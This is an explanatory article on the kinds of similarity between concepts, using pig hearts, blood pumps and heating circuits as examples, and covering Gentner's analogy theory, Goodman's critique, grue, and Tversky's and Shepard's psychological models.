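# Kinds of similarity between concepts and their effects on analogy and reasoning

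## Four ways in which two things can be alike

Similarity comes in degrees. A violin, for example, is more like a viola than like a drum. Much of thinking depends on similarity. People use it to sort objects into kinds, remember an old problem when a new one resembles it, and expect what is true of one thing to be true of similar things. Philosophers have mostly asked what similarity is and when it justifies an argument, while psychologists have measured it with ratings, memory tests and problem-solving tasks.

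Two things can be called similar because they look alike, because their parts are related in the same way, because the same causes are at work inside them, or because they do the same job. Someone who knows only that two things are "similar" does not know which of these holds, and so does not know what to conclude. The philosopher Nelson Goodman doubted that the word means anything until someone names a respect, the property or dimension in which the two things are alike. The human heart is a useful example because four very different things resemble it, each in a different way.

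### A heart and four things like it

A plastic model of the heart in a school laboratory has the shape of a real heart, roughly the same size, and four chambers in the right places. A student can correctly learn from it that a person's right ventricle lies in front, just behind the breastbone. But the student can infer almost nothing about how a heart works. The plastic does not contract, and the veins are painted blue as a teaching convention, although the blood in real veins is dark red.

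A pig's heart works by the same mechanism as a human one. An electrical wave spreads through the muscle, the muscle contracts, pressure in the ventricles rises and blood leaves through the valves. *Models of the human heart for biomedical research* (Streckfuss‐Bömeke, Zelarayán and colleagues, 2026) reports that a pig's heart weighs 145 to 450 grams and beats 70 to 120 times a minute at rest, while a human heart weighs 150 to 480 grams and beats 60 to 100 times. The paper also gives the ratio of the distance round the ventricles to the length of the electrical wave, which is 1.43 in pigs, 1.5 in humans and 0.34 in mice. This ratio matters for rhythm disorders in which a wave circles back and sets off the muscle again. Such a wave has room to circle in a pig's heart but very little in a mouse's, so the pig is a much better guide to these disorders.

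A pig's heart is a worse guide than the plastic model to where the parts of a human heart lie. Rios, Moussa and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive macroscopic living anatomy of the swine heart*, compared scans of pig and human hearts inside the chest. The pig's heart stands on its tip along the midline, with both ventricles behind the breastbone, while the human heart points to the left and is turned so that the right ventricle covers much of the left one. A surgeon who assumed that a patient's heart was laid out like a pig's would look for several vessels in the wrong place.

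A bold inference from pig to human is that a pig's heart could keep a person alive. Surgeons at the University of Maryland have tested it twice, and *Advancing cardiac xenotransplantation* (Abdelrehim, Hurst and colleagues, 2026) describes both cases. Each heart came from a pig with ten genetic changes and began pumping at once. The first, implanted in January 2022, worked well for 47 days, and doctors withdrew support on day 60. The second, implanted in September 2023, began to fail on day 29, and support ended on day 40. Both hearts showed the kind of damage that antibodies cause to the lining of blood vessels, though a pig virus and some of the treatment may have contributed in the first patient. The second heart also grew from 273 to 480 grams, although one of the genetic changes was meant to limit growth. Pig and human hearts are alike as pumps, which supported the correct inference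 that a pig's heart would pump in a person, but that likeness is no evidence that the heart would last, because that depends on how the recipient's immune system treats pig tissue.

A rotary blood pump looks nothing like a heart, but it does the same job. Surgeons implant one when a patient's left ventricle, the chamber that drives blood round the body, is failing. The pump's spinning rotor moves blood from the ventricle into the circulation, so one can infer that the organs will get their blood. *Physiologic effects of different hemodynamic patterns of LVAD* (Mao, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a review of these devices, describes a follow-up of 58 patients with older or newer pumps in which liver and kidney function improved within months. One cannot infer, however, that the pump works in the same way as a heart. It runs continuously, which weakens the pulse, and at one hospital 12 of 55 patients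 with continuous pumps bled from the gut, compared with 3 of 46 with an older type that imitated the heartbeat. The fast rotor probably contributes to the bleeding, because it breaks up a protein that blood needs for clotting. But the older type was heavy and prone to breaking down, and patients survived longer with the continuous pumps, although these are less like a heart.

Last, two things can share a pattern of relations between their parts. HippoCampus (2006), an online teaching resource, introduces the circulation of the blood by comparing it to a central-heating circuit. The pump corresponds to the heart, the pipes to the blood vessels, the hot water to the blood, the furnace to the lungs and the radiators to the organs. The paired parts don't look alike and the two systems have different purposes, but the shared pattern still supports inferences. If the pump stops, the radiators go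 cold however hard the furnace burns, and if the heart stops, the organs run out of oxygen however full the lungs are. Physiologists have used this kind of likeness a lot. According to *Reflections on physiology and modelling*, a 2024 essay, they borrowed from engineers the picture of the circulation as a pump and a series of resistors under feedback control. Inferences go wrong where the patterns differ. Water passes the pump once on each trip round the house, but human blood passes the heart twice, once on its way to the lungs and once on its way to the rest of the body. The heating circuit is a closer match for the circulation of a fish, which is a single loop.

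### The vocabulary

Most of the terms for stating these differences come from the psychologist Dedre Gentner. An attribute is a property that one states of a single thing, such as "is red" or "weighs 300 grams". A relation holds between two or more things: the aorta is larger than the artery that feeds the heart muscle. Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*, writes an attribute with one argument, as in LARGE(x), and a relation with at least two, as in COLLIDE(x, y). A higher-order relation is a relation between relations. That the pressure in the arteries is higher than the pressure in the veins is one relation, and that blood flows from the arteries to the veins is another. "The pressure difference causes the flow" connects the two:

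CAUSE [HIGHER (arterial pressure, venous pressure), FLOW (blood, arteries, veins)]

The notation makes the distinction between attributes and relations look firmer than it is. "Large" implies a comparison, since a large star is large relative to a typical star. Gentner still counts it as an attribute when the typical star is not part of the situation under discussion. "The sun is larger than the planet" is a relation because the sun and the planet both belong to the solar system. The classification depends on how people think of a situation, and others are logically possible. Strictly speaking, the similarity is therefore between concepts, and a cardiologist and a child who compare the same two hearts may be comparing different concepts.

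When someone reasons from a familiar case to another, the familiar case is the base and the other is the target. In the heating example, the house is the base and the body is the target. The mapping pairs their elements, the pump with the heart and the pipes with the vessels. Something in the base is usually left unpaired, and this suggests a candidate inference, which is something true of the base that may also be true of the target but still needs checking. For example, the house has a thermostat, so the body may also have something that regulates its circulation. This inference is useful but wrong in detail, because the nervous system and the kidneys do regulate circulation, but they adjust the heart and the vessels, whereas a thermostat commonly switches the furnace.

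Property induction is simpler. It means inferring that one kind of thing has a property because another kind has it, and it requires no pairing of parts. For example, we can correctly infer that people probably have valves between the chambers of the heart because pigs do. The same reasoning would lead us to infer, wrongly, that people have alpha-Gal, a sugar pigs carry on the walls of their blood vessels. Many people have antibodies against this sugar, and Abdelrehim and colleagues explain that these can begin destroying an unmodified pig organ within minutes of blood reaching it.

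With these terms it is possible to give first definitions of the four kinds.

| Kind | The two things are alike in | They may differ in | Beside a human heart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface similarity | the attributes of the objects involved, such as appearance, setting or characters | how they work | a plastic anatomical model |
| Structural similarity | the pattern of relations, whatever objects fill it | the objects themselves | the pump in a central-heating circuit |
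| Causal similarity | which features produce or prevent which others, and by what mechanism | looks and position | a pig's heart |
| Functional similarity | role, use or purpose | mechanism | a rotary blood pump |

### Where the kinds overlap

Two things can be alike in more than one of the ways in the table. A pig's heart and a human heart belong in every row because both are red, muscular and about the same size, their chambers and valves connect in the same order, their muscle contracts for the same reasons, and both pump blood. Gentner calls a comparison with many shared attributes and many shared relations literal similarity. If the relations match but few attributes do, the comparison is an analogy. Literal similarity and analogy lie on a continuum.

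The plastic model is hard to classify because it shares some relations with a heart, such as the right ventricle lying in front of the left. By the strict definition, it therefore has some structural similarity to a heart as well. *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer* (Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus, 1993) allows for such cases. Its surface matches share attributes and simple relations between objects, but not the higher-order relations that tie the simple ones into a system. The model fits that description well because it has the layout of a heart, but its parts don't cause anything to happen.

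Two things can be structurally similar but have different functions. A radiator has the same place in a heating system as an organ has in the circulatory system, but the radiator gives off the heat that water brings, while the organ uses up the oxygen and nutrients that blood brings. If both functions are described loosely as "receiving a delivery", they are the same. Whether two things share a function often depends on how finely that function is described.

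Researchers disagree about whether causal similarity is a separate kind. In structure-mapping theory, Gentner's account of analogy, CAUSE is one higher-order relation among others, so two things that share causal relations are structurally similar in that respect. *Analogy*, a 2025 encyclopedia article by Gentner, reports an opposing view from Lee and Holyoak, who argued in 2008 that causal analogies require different mental processes from mathematical or perceptual ones. In their view, causes have a special use in inference because they let people predict whether an outcome will occur in the target. Defenders of a single process reply that mathematical and perceptual analogies show the same pattern of inferences.

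However that argument is settled, a separate row for causal similarity is useful in practice, because causal similarity as the table defines it includes the mechanism, and two things can share an abstract causal pattern without sharing a mechanism. In both the house's heating and the body, a pressure difference causes the flow, but an electric motor produces the difference in the heating and contracting muscle produces it in the body. A drug that weakens muscle will therefore slow the blood of a pig and of a person but won't affect the heating.

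### Seeming alike, coming to mind, supporting an inference

Someone who asks how similar two things are may want to know how alike they seem when both are in view, whether one would make a person think of the other (which psychologists call retrieval), or how much a person can conclude about the second from the first. If similarity were a single quantity, pairs that scored high on one of these measures would score high on all of them.

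Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus tested this with short stories. In one, a hawk named Karla sees a hunter whose arrows have no feathers. The hunter shoots at her and misses, Karla offers him some of her feathers, and he gratefully promises never to shoot at hawks again. They wrote four partners for each story, all with similar events. The first retold the story with an eagle and a sportsman. The second kept the plot but replaced the characters with two countries. A small country survives a badly aimed missile attack, offers to sell the attacker its computers, and gets a promise of peace. In the third, the eagle gives away her feathers first and is then killed by a bolt fitted with them. The fourth used that unhappy plot with the two countries.

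In their second experiment, 36 students read 20 of the original stories, mixed with 12 others. A week later they read one partner for each original and wrote down any earlier story it brought to mind. Separate groups of 20 rated pairs of stories from 1 to 5, either on how similar they were or on how sound the match was, meaning how well a reader could predict the second story from the first.

| The partner shares with the original | Rated similarity | Rated soundness | Originals recalled |
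|---|---|---|---|
| characters, events and plot | 4.50 | 4.41 | 56% |
| events and plot | 4.09 | 4.16 | 12% |
| characters and events | 3.40 | 2.70 | 53% |
| events only | 2.88 | 2.58 | 9% |

Readers thought the story of the two countries at peace was more like Karla's than the story of the dying eagle was, and a much better basis for prediction, but it was far less likely to remind people of Karla's story. Across the 80 pairs, recall had practically no correlation with soundness (0.008) and no reliable correlation with rated similarity (0.17). Similarity and soundness ratings correlated at 0.69, so people who have both stories in front of them judge similarity by more than surface features. However, shared characters raised the similarity ratings and made no reliable difference to soundness.

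Soundness here is a judgment by readers, who can be wrong. An inference about an invented story can't be checked any further, but one about hearts can. The Maryland transplants depended on facts about antibodies that no one could have learned by rating pig and human hearts. Gentner's article therefore treats evaluation as a separate step, after retrieval and mapping. The pairing of elements must be consistent, the inferences must not contradict what is already known about the target, and they should be relevant to the goal, if there is one. Inferences that meet all these criteria can still be false.

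The researchers designed their stories to separate the kinds of similarity. These kinds are separate less often in ordinary experience, and Gentner notes that things alike on the surface are often alike in their relations too. For example, most objects that look like a heart and are found inside an animal's chest pump blood.

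## Does similarity mean anything before a respect is named?

In *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (Goodman, 1970), Nelson Goodman calls similarity "a pretender, an impostor, a quack". In each stricture, he rejects a use that philosophers had made of similarity, such as explaining metaphor or distinguishing pictures from descriptions. In the seventh and most general, he argues that nobody can define or measure similarity by the properties two things share.

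### Counting shared properties

Defining similarity as sharing at least one property makes everything similar to everything else, so nobody would learn anything from hearing that two things are similar. Even a human heart and a bus timetable share a property, since both weigh less than a ton. Requiring similar things to share all their properties is no better, because no two things do.

Counting shared properties does not show that a pig's heart is more like a human heart than a radiator is, if any collection of things counts as a property. Goodman treats each property as a class, so being red corresponds to the class of red things. But a human heart and a radiator also form a class, so there is a property that only those two have. If every class counts, every pair of things shares the same number of properties.

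Suppose the world contains only a human heart, a pig's heart, a rotary pump and a radiator. Each object can be either in or out of a class, so there are 16 possible classes, counting the empty one. Four of these contain both hearts, since the pump and the radiator can each still be in or out. Four also contain both the human heart and the radiator.

| Classes with both hearts | Classes with the human heart and the radiator |
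|---|---|
| the two hearts alone | the human heart and the radiator alone |
| the two hearts and the pump | the human heart, the radiator and the pump |
| the two hearts and the radiator | the human heart, the radiator and the pig's heart |
| all four objects | all four objects |

If every class of objects counts as a property, then n objects give 2^n properties. Any two objects share 2^(n−2) of these, because each of the other n − 2 objects can be either in or out of the class. Another 2^(n−2) belong only to the first of the two, and 2^(n−2) only to the second. Blumson (2022), in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, measures the degree of resemblance by dividing the number of properties two things share by the number that at least one of them has. Every pair then scores exactly one third. If there are infinitely many objects, all these numbers are infinite and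 the fraction is undefined.

Satosi Watanabe, a physicist, proved a version that counts predicates instead of classes, so it does not depend on calling every class a property. A predicate, such as "is red", is what remains of a sentence when one takes out a name. Watanabe called his result the theorem of the ugly duckling because it implies that an ugly duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

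Blumson illustrates the proof with the throw of a die. There are six fully specific predicates, from "lands one" to "lands six". Any other predicate about the result amounts to some of these joined by "or", so "lands even" means "lands two or four or six". Each of the six can be included or left out, which gives 64 predicates. A two and a four both satisfy "lands even", and a two and a three both satisfy "lands two or three". Of the 64 predicates, any two different results share exactly 16. Only "lands even" sounds like a real likeness, but counting gives it the same weight as "lands two or three".

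Most philosophers treat this result as a sign that a premise is wrong, but some come close to accepting it. Blumson quotes a book on biodiversity in which James Maclaurin and Kim Sterelny call the project of classifying organisms by overall similarity "hopeless".

### Who decides what is important?

Goodman agreed that giving more weight to important properties would make some pairs more similar than others, but he objected that importance shifts with context and interest. His example is the baggage at an airport check-in. A spectator may notice shape, size, colour and material, while the pilot cares about weight and the passenger about destination and owner. Two identical black suitcases, one bound for Oslo and the other for Lima, are therefore a close match for the spectator but a poor one for the passenger. In another example, one glass holds water, a second holds hydrochloric acid, which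 is also colourless, and a third holds water dyed red. The first two look most alike, but a thirsty person should group the first with the third because both are safe to drink.

The weights therefore depend on who is comparing, and when. Motion is also relative, since a train moves relative to the track but not to its passengers, and physicists still talk of motion. Goodman thought similarity was worse off, because naming a respect makes the word "similar" redundant, whereas naming a frame of reference completes the statement that the train moves. "The two hearts are similar in having four chambers" means only that both have four chambers. On this view, "is similar to" is "little more than a blank to be filled".

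This last step is much stronger than the steps before it. A judgment of similarity could always depend on some selection of respects and still add something to them.

Another approach would be to define properties in terms of similarity, so that similarity would not depend on a prior list of properties. It assumes that if every two things in a group are alike, the whole group shares a quality. Goodman objected with the example of three two-coloured discs, one red and blue, one blue and yellow, and one yellow and red. Any two discs share a colour, but no colour is common to all three. Logicians have since found conditions under which the method recovers the right properties, though some are hard to believe. One of these rules out any property that belongs to only some of the things that have another property, as scarlet belongs to only some red things.

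### Green and grue

Goodman had already challenged the idea that similarity guides prediction, with an example that Bergström (1993) traces to a lecture Goodman gave in London in 1953. Every emerald examined so far has been green, so people expect the next one to be green. But suppose a thing is "grue" if someone examines it before a future date, say 1 January 2100, and it is green, or if nobody examines it before that date and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is then also grue. The same evidence therefore seems to support "all emeralds are grue", which implies that an emerald first examined in 2101 will be blue.

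Nobody expects that, but it is hard to say what is wrong with "grue". We can't reject it just because its definition mentions a date, since which definitions mention a date depends on which words one starts with. Let "bleen" apply to blue things examined before 2100 and to green things not examined before then. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before 2100, and otherwise bleen".

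Adding that the future will be like the past does not help either. A blue emerald in 2101 would be like all the earlier ones in being grue. *Seven Strictures on Similarity* gives a version with a graph, in which some measurements lie on a straight line and one expects the next to lie on it too. But wherever the next point falls, some curve passes through it and all the earlier points, so it will be like them in lying on that curve. This difficulty is similar to the one about counting. Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, treated grue emeralds and the ugly duckling as two cases of one general theorem.

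The philosopher W. V. Quine replied that similarity does distinguish "green" from "grue". Two green emeralds are more alike than two grue ones if one of the grue ones is green and the other blue. In Quine's view, green things form a kind, grue things do not, and induction works for kinds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* defines a natural kind as a grouping that does not depend on humans. The chemical elements are the standard example.

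Quine thought that people are born with part of their standard of similarity. The encyclopedia article *Natural kind* quotes his example of an animal that, after being rewarded for responding to a red circle, responds to a pink ellipse more readily than to a blue triangle. Without some sense that certain qualities are closer than others, the animal could never form a habit, because every new stimulus would be equally similar to the circle. *Evolution Quotes* (2012) reprints a passage in which Quine credits natural selection with the fit between this inborn sense and the world. He added that people's standards change as they grow up, and that scientific hypotheses eventually supply better ones.

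This is a good explanation of why people project "green" and not "grue", but a weak reason to think that they will still be right in 2101. Natural selection has acted only on the past, and an animal that expected emeralds to be grue would have done just as well so far. Quine also conceded a good deal to Goodman. In his essay *Natural Kinds* (1969), he took it as a sign of a science's maturity that it no longer needs a general notion of similarity because it has specific measures instead.

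Goodman suspected that the practice of induction provides the standards of similarity, rather than the other way round, so that green things strike people as alike partly because "green" has a long record of use in predictions. His position would gain support from Valero's (2023) *Bare Projectibilism and Natural Kinds*, which identifies how natural a kind is with how well it supports such predictions. If that is correct, saying that green things form a natural kind only restates the success of "green" and does not explain it.

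The two sides may be closer than they look. Hacking (2007) reports in *Natural Kinds* that Goodman held that some kinds are relevant for this or that purpose and that nothing more general is true of them. A fact about nature, such as a fact about an atom's nucleus, can still make a kind relevant. A doctor's purpose may be to keep a patient alive, but biology determines which properties of a pig's heart matter for that purpose.

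### Properties that are more natural than others

David Lewis accepted the counting result but drew a different conclusion from it. As Blumson quotes him, any two things share infinitely many properties and fail to share infinitely many others, so properties in this abundant sense "do nothing to capture facts of resemblance". Lewis thought that a small minority of properties, the natural or sparse ones, do capture them, and that physics has a short list of the most fundamental, such as mass and charge. Belonging to the class that consists of a human heart and a radiator is far from fundamental in this sense.

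Blumson doubts that restricting which properties count is enough. Two suitcases do not usually resemble each other in the charge of their particles, so a list of properties from fundamental physics needs many additions before it can describe ordinary likeness. A list of the right length is also hard to find. Dropping the predicates that nothing satisfies changes none of the shared totals, because two things can share only predicates that they satisfy. If one keeps only the fully specific predicates, a die that lands two has nothing in common with a die that lands four, and every pair scores zero instead of one third. David Armstrong's influential theory allows properties formed with "and" but none formed with "or" or "not". Blumson argues that on this theory nothing has more than one property, and the scores are again zero.

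Blumson's own solution is to keep all the properties and weight them by how natural or important they are. Blumson thus agrees with Goodman that counting properties alone is useless and that something has to rank them. The remaining dispute is whether the ranking comes from the world or from the person making the comparison.

Some similarities between colours seem to be in the world and to have little to do with anyone's purposes. Blue seems more like purple than like yellow, even though there are countless artificial respects in which it is more like yellow, such as belonging to the class of blue and yellow. Goodman anticipated such cases and replied with musical pitch. Middle C has about 262 vibrations per second, the D next to it 294, and the C an octave higher 523. By that measure middle C is closer to D, but it is at least as natural to group the two Cs. Colours also have more than one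 reasonable order. Violet and red light are at opposite ends of the visible spectrum, but violet and red are close together on a colour wheel.

Goodman's reply shows that even very simple qualities can have a few competing orderings, but not that countless orderings have equal standing. A defender of natural properties can accept a choice between ordering tones by vibrations and by octaves, as long as "grue" and the class of blue and yellow don't count as natural.

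### Respects that depend on context

Someone could also accept that the weights vary but question whether this matters, since psychologists can study the variation if it is regular. *Respects for Similarity* (Medin, Goldstone and Gentner, 1993) describes an experiment of this kind by the psychologist Amos Tversky. In the 1970s, when Poland and Hungary were communist, he asked people which of three countries was most similar to Austria.

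| Choices offered | Chose Sweden | Chose Hungary |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden, Poland, Hungary | 49% | 36% |
| Sweden, Norway, Hungary | 14% | 60% |

Sweden and Hungary were options both times, but replacing Poland with Norway reversed which one people judged more similar to Austria. Tversky had predicted this from how a separate group sorted the countries. With Poland in the set, people tended to divide the countries by political system, which put Austria with Sweden. With Norway in the set, they tended to divide them by geography, which put Austria with Hungary. Lawrence Barsalou found a similar shift with animals. People judged a snake and a raccoon to be much more alike when he mentioned pets than when he gave no context.

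A theory can accommodate such results by replacing the single scale of similarity with a family of scales, one for each context. Psychologists have formal models that do this by changing either the weights on lists of features or the dimensions along which they measure distance. This answers the complaint that similarity is too unstable for science, but it also means that "How similar are Austria and Sweden?" has no answer until a context is given. The models also need a list of relevant features before they can start. Medin and colleagues quote Tversky's admission that this list is the product of an earlier process of extraction, and critics of similarity can fairly say that the earlier process is what needs explaining.

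### Respects that come from the comparison

To explain part of that process, Medin and colleagues proposed that people work out some of the features of two things while comparing them, rather than starting with a complete list for each. In their account, people notice a feature in one thing and check whether the other has it too.

In their first experiment, 24 students listed what the two drawings in each pair had in common and how they differed. One drawing had three clear prongs and, on the right, a bump that could be a fourth prong or part of the base. Some students saw it beside a figure with exactly three prongs, and others saw it beside a figure with exactly four. Across the 17 sets with an ambiguous drawing like this, an average of 15.75 descriptions per set fitted the partner the student had seen, and 4.86 fitted the one they had not seen.

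The pattern also held for the differences alone, by 7.20 to 4.76. Beside the four-pronged figure, for example, students often wrote that the ambiguous drawing had a warped prong, which assumes that it has four. The pattern reversed in four other sets with unambiguous drawings, where 6.25 descriptions mentioned what the drawing shared with its partner and 19.25 mentioned what set it apart. The partner therefore influenced how people read an unclear feature, rather than just leading them to list similarities.

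In a second experiment, which used words, the researchers asked 36 students how similar one thing was to another and had them list common properties. Students were more likely to mention that dogs and cows both live on farms when asked how similar dogs are to cows than when asked how similar cows are to dogs. Of the properties that two judges agreed were more typical of one side, 368 fitted the base (cows, when dogs are compared to cows) and 312 the target, a modest difference. Some students also changed their ratings, and 22 of the 34 changes were upwards. This is slight evidence that people go on finding common features as they compare.

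In the third experiment, 63 students rated pairs of words for similarity from 1 to 9, sometimes one pair at a time and sometimes two pairs together. Black and white scored 2.2 alone and 4.0 when the students also had to compare black with red, probably because black and white look like opposites until a third colour reminds people that neither has a hue. Students rated sunrise as more similar to sunbeam than to sunset when the pairs appeared separately (5.2 to 4.6), but more similar to sunset when they appeared together (6.4 to 5.7).

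Medin and colleagues agree with Goodman that things are similar only in certain respects, and that these respects are very flexible, "even disturbingly flexible." They also acknowledge that their first experiment cannot separate an effect of comparison from an effect of context in general. But their results show that respects can be settled without anyone naming them, which is why people can understand a remark that two things are similar even when the speaker does not say how.

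Defenders of similarity also answer the charge that the word "similar" is redundant. Most judgments of similarity combine many respects, and a list of those respects doesn't show how people combine them. In studies of categorization, matches and mismatches seem to multiply rather than add, so a single serious mismatch can outweigh several matches. A speaker may also deliberately say "similar" without naming a respect, to leave room for likenesses that nobody has found yet.

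Their example is "Quaggas are similar to zebras", said to someone who has never heard of quaggas. They guess, without data, that the hearer would be fairly confident that quaggas have hooves and less sure that they have stripes, because hooves go with more of a zebra's other properties than stripes do. These expectations would serve the hearer well, since the quagga, an extinct South African zebra, had hooves and was striped mainly on the front half of its body. The hearer learns something about quaggas even though the speaker named no respect. Goodman could reply that the inference depends on what the hearer already knows about zebras, and for the most part it does.

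## Surface similarity: shared features and distance

Psychologists have two standard ways to quantify surface similarity, or likeness in attributes. They can treat each thing as a point in a space and measure the distance between the points, or treat each thing as a list of features and compare the lists. Goodman's objection that similarity depends on the choice of respects applies to both methods, but both make explicit where that choice is made.

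### Things as points in a space

Suppose three suitcases differ only in volume and weight.

| Suitcase | Volume | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 litres | 10 kg |
| B | 44 litres | 20 kg |
| C | 60 litres | 11 kg |

Each suitcase is a point on a graph with volume on one axis and weight on the other. The distance between two points represents how different the suitcases are. The simplest way to measure it is to add the difference in volume to the difference in weight. A is then 4 + 10 = 14 units from B and 20 + 1 = 21 units from C, so A is more similar to B than to C.

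With colours or faces, researchers seldom know in advance which dimensions people use, so they often work backwards. They ask people how alike many pairs of things are, and a computer program arranges the points so that pairs with high ratings end up close together. This method is called multidimensional scaling. (Language models also place words in a space, by means of long lists of numbers called embedding vectors.)

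A distance in the mathematical sense, written δ(a,b), obeys three rules, or axioms:

- Minimality: δ(a,b) ≥ δ(a,a) = 0. Everything is at distance zero from itself, and nothing is closer to it than that.
- Symmetry: δ(a,b) = δ(b,a). It is as far from a to b as from b to a.
- The triangle inequality: δ(a,b) + δ(b,c) ≥ δ(a,c). Going from a to c by way of b is never shorter than going directly.

These are obviously true of points on a graph. As claims about people's judgments of similarity, they could be false.

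### Shepard's law

A pigeon that has learned to peck at a yellow light for food will also peck at a slightly orange one, though less often. Psychologists call this generalization. In 1987 the psychologist Roger Shepard proposed a law for how its strength, g, falls with distance:

g(a,b) = e^(−k·δ(a,b))

The constant k sets how steeply generalization falls with distance. An exponential curve falls by the same fraction over each unit of distance, so if generalization is half as strong at one unit as at zero, it is a quarter as strong at two units and an eighth as strong at three.

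*Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization* (Shepard and Kannappan, 1990) summarizes Shepard's explanation. An animal that has eaten one good berry can assume that the berry's size falls within a range of good sizes, but it doesn't know where the range lies or how wide it is. Suppose the range is equally likely to be 2, 4 or 8 millimetres wide, and the first berry is equally likely to be anywhere in it. If the range is 4 millimetres wide, it has a 50% chance of including a berry 2 millimetres larger than the first. Averaged over the three widths, the chance that a second berry is good is 42% if it is 2 millimetres larger, 17% at 4 millimetres and 8% at 6. The curve drops steeply and then flattens, like an exponential. It is exactly exponential if the probability of each width L is proportional to L·e^(−kL). As the animal learns which other berries are good, the curve should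 move towards the true probabilities.

The law has held up well in different settings. *Shepard's Universal Law Supported by Honeybees in Spatial Generalization* reports that bees followed it when they generalized over the distance and direction of a landmark. *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (2023) extends it to three sets of natural images, with judgments from 2,406 people in the United States. Alvarez, in *Unsupervised categorization as similarity-based generalization*, reports the same pattern in how people sort things into kinds. When people made up names for unfamiliar objects, the chance that two objects got the same name fell exponentially as they became less alike.

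The law describes psychological distance, so generalization need not fall exponentially with physical measures such as length or wavelength. The law also applies only once someone has a space in which to measure that distance, and it does not determine which dimensions the space should have.

### Things as lists of features

A few dimensions may be enough for colours and tones, but faces, countries and personalities differ in a great many separate qualities. For things like these, Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, proposed the contrast model:

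s(a,b) = θf(A∩B) − αf(A∖B) − βf(B∖A)

Here s(a,b) is the similarity of a to b, and A and B are their sets of features. A∩B contains the features they share, A∖B those that only a has, and B∖A those that only b has. The function f measures salience, or how much a set of features stands out, and θ, α and β are weights of zero or more. Shared features raise similarity and unshared ones lower it. For example, if we treat capital letters as collections of lines, E is more like F than like I because it shares more lines with F.

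Tversky proved that a formula of this form can reproduce people's rankings of pairs by similarity if those rankings meet five conditions. The model also avoids the ugly duckling result that all pairs are equally similar, because people compare only a short list of features and f weights some more than others.

The plastic model of a heart makes a good worked example. Suppose a student has these six features in mind, with these saliences:

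| Feature | Salience | Plastic model | Real heart |
|---|---|---|---|
| heart-shaped | 4 | yes | yes |
| four-chambered | 3 | yes | yes |
| fist-sized | 1 | yes | yes |
| plastic | 2 | yes | no |
| beating | 4 | no | yes |
| muscular | 3 | no | yes |

The shared features add up to 8, those of the model alone to 2, and those of the real heart alone to 7. Let θ = 1, α = 0.6 and β = 0.2. Then:

s(model, heart) = 8 − 0.6 × 2 − 0.2 × 7 = 5.4

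s(heart, model) = 8 − 0.6 × 7 − 0.2 × 2 = 3.4

The plastic model is more like the heart than the heart is like the model because α is larger than β. Tversky expects α to be larger because people who judge how similar a is to b concentrate on a, so the features that only a has count for more. The real heart has more salient features of its own, and they lower the similarity score more when the heart comes first. If α and β were both 0.4, the score would be 4.4 in either direction. In *Studies of Similarity*, Tversky and Gati use the same reasoning to explain why a toy train is quite similar to a real train but a real train is less similar to a toy one.

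Tversky tested whether feature lists predict similarity by having 48 people rate the similarity of all 66 pairs of 12 vehicles, which ranged from airplanes to sleds. Another 40 people listed the features of each vehicle. The number of features a pair shared correlated with its rated similarity at 0.68, and the number that only one of them had correlated at −0.36. Using both numbers gave a correlation of 0.72, which rose to 0.87 when Tversky weighted each feature by how many people had mentioned it. The people who listed the features had not rated any pairs, so nobody had picked the features to fit the ratings.

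### North Korea, China and the axioms

If similarity is a distance, North Korea must be exactly as similar to China as China is to North Korea. Tversky tested this with 69 Israeli students and 21 pairs of countries. In every pair, most students preferred to put the less prominent country first, and 66 students preferred to say that North Korea is similar to "Red China" rather than the reverse.

That could just be a habit of speech, so two more groups of 77 students rated the similarity of the pairs from 1 to 20, each group in one direction. North Korea's similarity to China averaged about 14.2, and China's similarity to North Korea 13.1. Across all the pairs the average difference was only 0.42 points, and some pairs went the other way. Students rated Japan slightly more similar to the Philippines (12.4) than the Philippines to Japan (11.9), although Japan was the more prominent country.

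Another experiment measured errors instead of ratings. Thirty-two people saw two letters flash up one after the other and pressed a key to show whether they were the same. One of the letters was a standard they knew in advance. People wrongly answered "same" 17.1% of the time when the standard contained all the lines of the other letter, as E contains those of F, and 12.4% of the time when the other letter contained all the lines of the standard. The asymmetry is therefore real but often small, and Tversky thought symmetry was still a useful approximation in many settings.

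Tversky's case against the triangle inequality is weaker. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are geographically close, and Cuba was similar to Russia because both were communist, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. If someone rates these distances as 1, 1 and 5, they violate the inequality, because 1 + 1 is less than 5. But ratings mainly show which pairs are further apart and do not fix where zero is, so we can add 3 to each distance without changing the order. This gives 4, 4 and 8, which satisfy the inequality. Tversky accepted that such examples do not strictly refute the inequality.

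Minimality has problems too. In some recognition experiments, people identify one object as another more often than they identify it correctly. If confusion measures similarity, the first object is more similar to the second than to itself.

A single distance also implies that the more similar of two pairs must be the less different one. This is usually true, and ratings of similarity and difference for 21 pairs of countries correlated at −0.98. But when Tversky and Gati asked 30 students which pair was more similar, West and East Germany or Ceylon and Nepal, 67% chose the Germanys. When they asked another 30 which pair was more different, 70% also chose the Germanys. The students knew a lot about the two Germanys, so they could think of many features the countries shared and many they did not. The contrast model can explain the result if people give more weight to shared features when judging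 similarity than when judging difference.

### Several spaces and adjustable weights

In 2000, the philosopher and cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors defended the view of similarity as distance by replacing the single space with several. In his theory of conceptual spaces, people have separate spaces for colour, taste, shape, time and so on, and use only some of them in any given context. Jamaica is close to Cuba in a geographical space, and Cuba was close to Russia in a political one. Because these short distances don't have to be in the same space, they don't violate the triangle inequality.

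Context can also change how much weight each dimension of a space has in measuring distance. Asking how similar North Korea is to China may weight the dimensions differently from asking how similar China is to North Korea, so the two answers can differ even though distance is symmetric under each set of weights.

Stretching an axis is the same as giving that dimension more weight. For the suitcases, the distance becomes w₁ × (difference in volume) + w₂ × (difference in weight). Goodman's spectator might consider only volume, setting w₂ to zero, which puts A closest to B. The pilot considers only weight, setting w₁ to zero, which puts A closest to C. Even a change of units can reverse the order. With w₁ and w₂ equal, A is 14 units from B and 21 from C when weight is measured in kilograms, but about 26 from B and 22 from C when it is measured in pounds.

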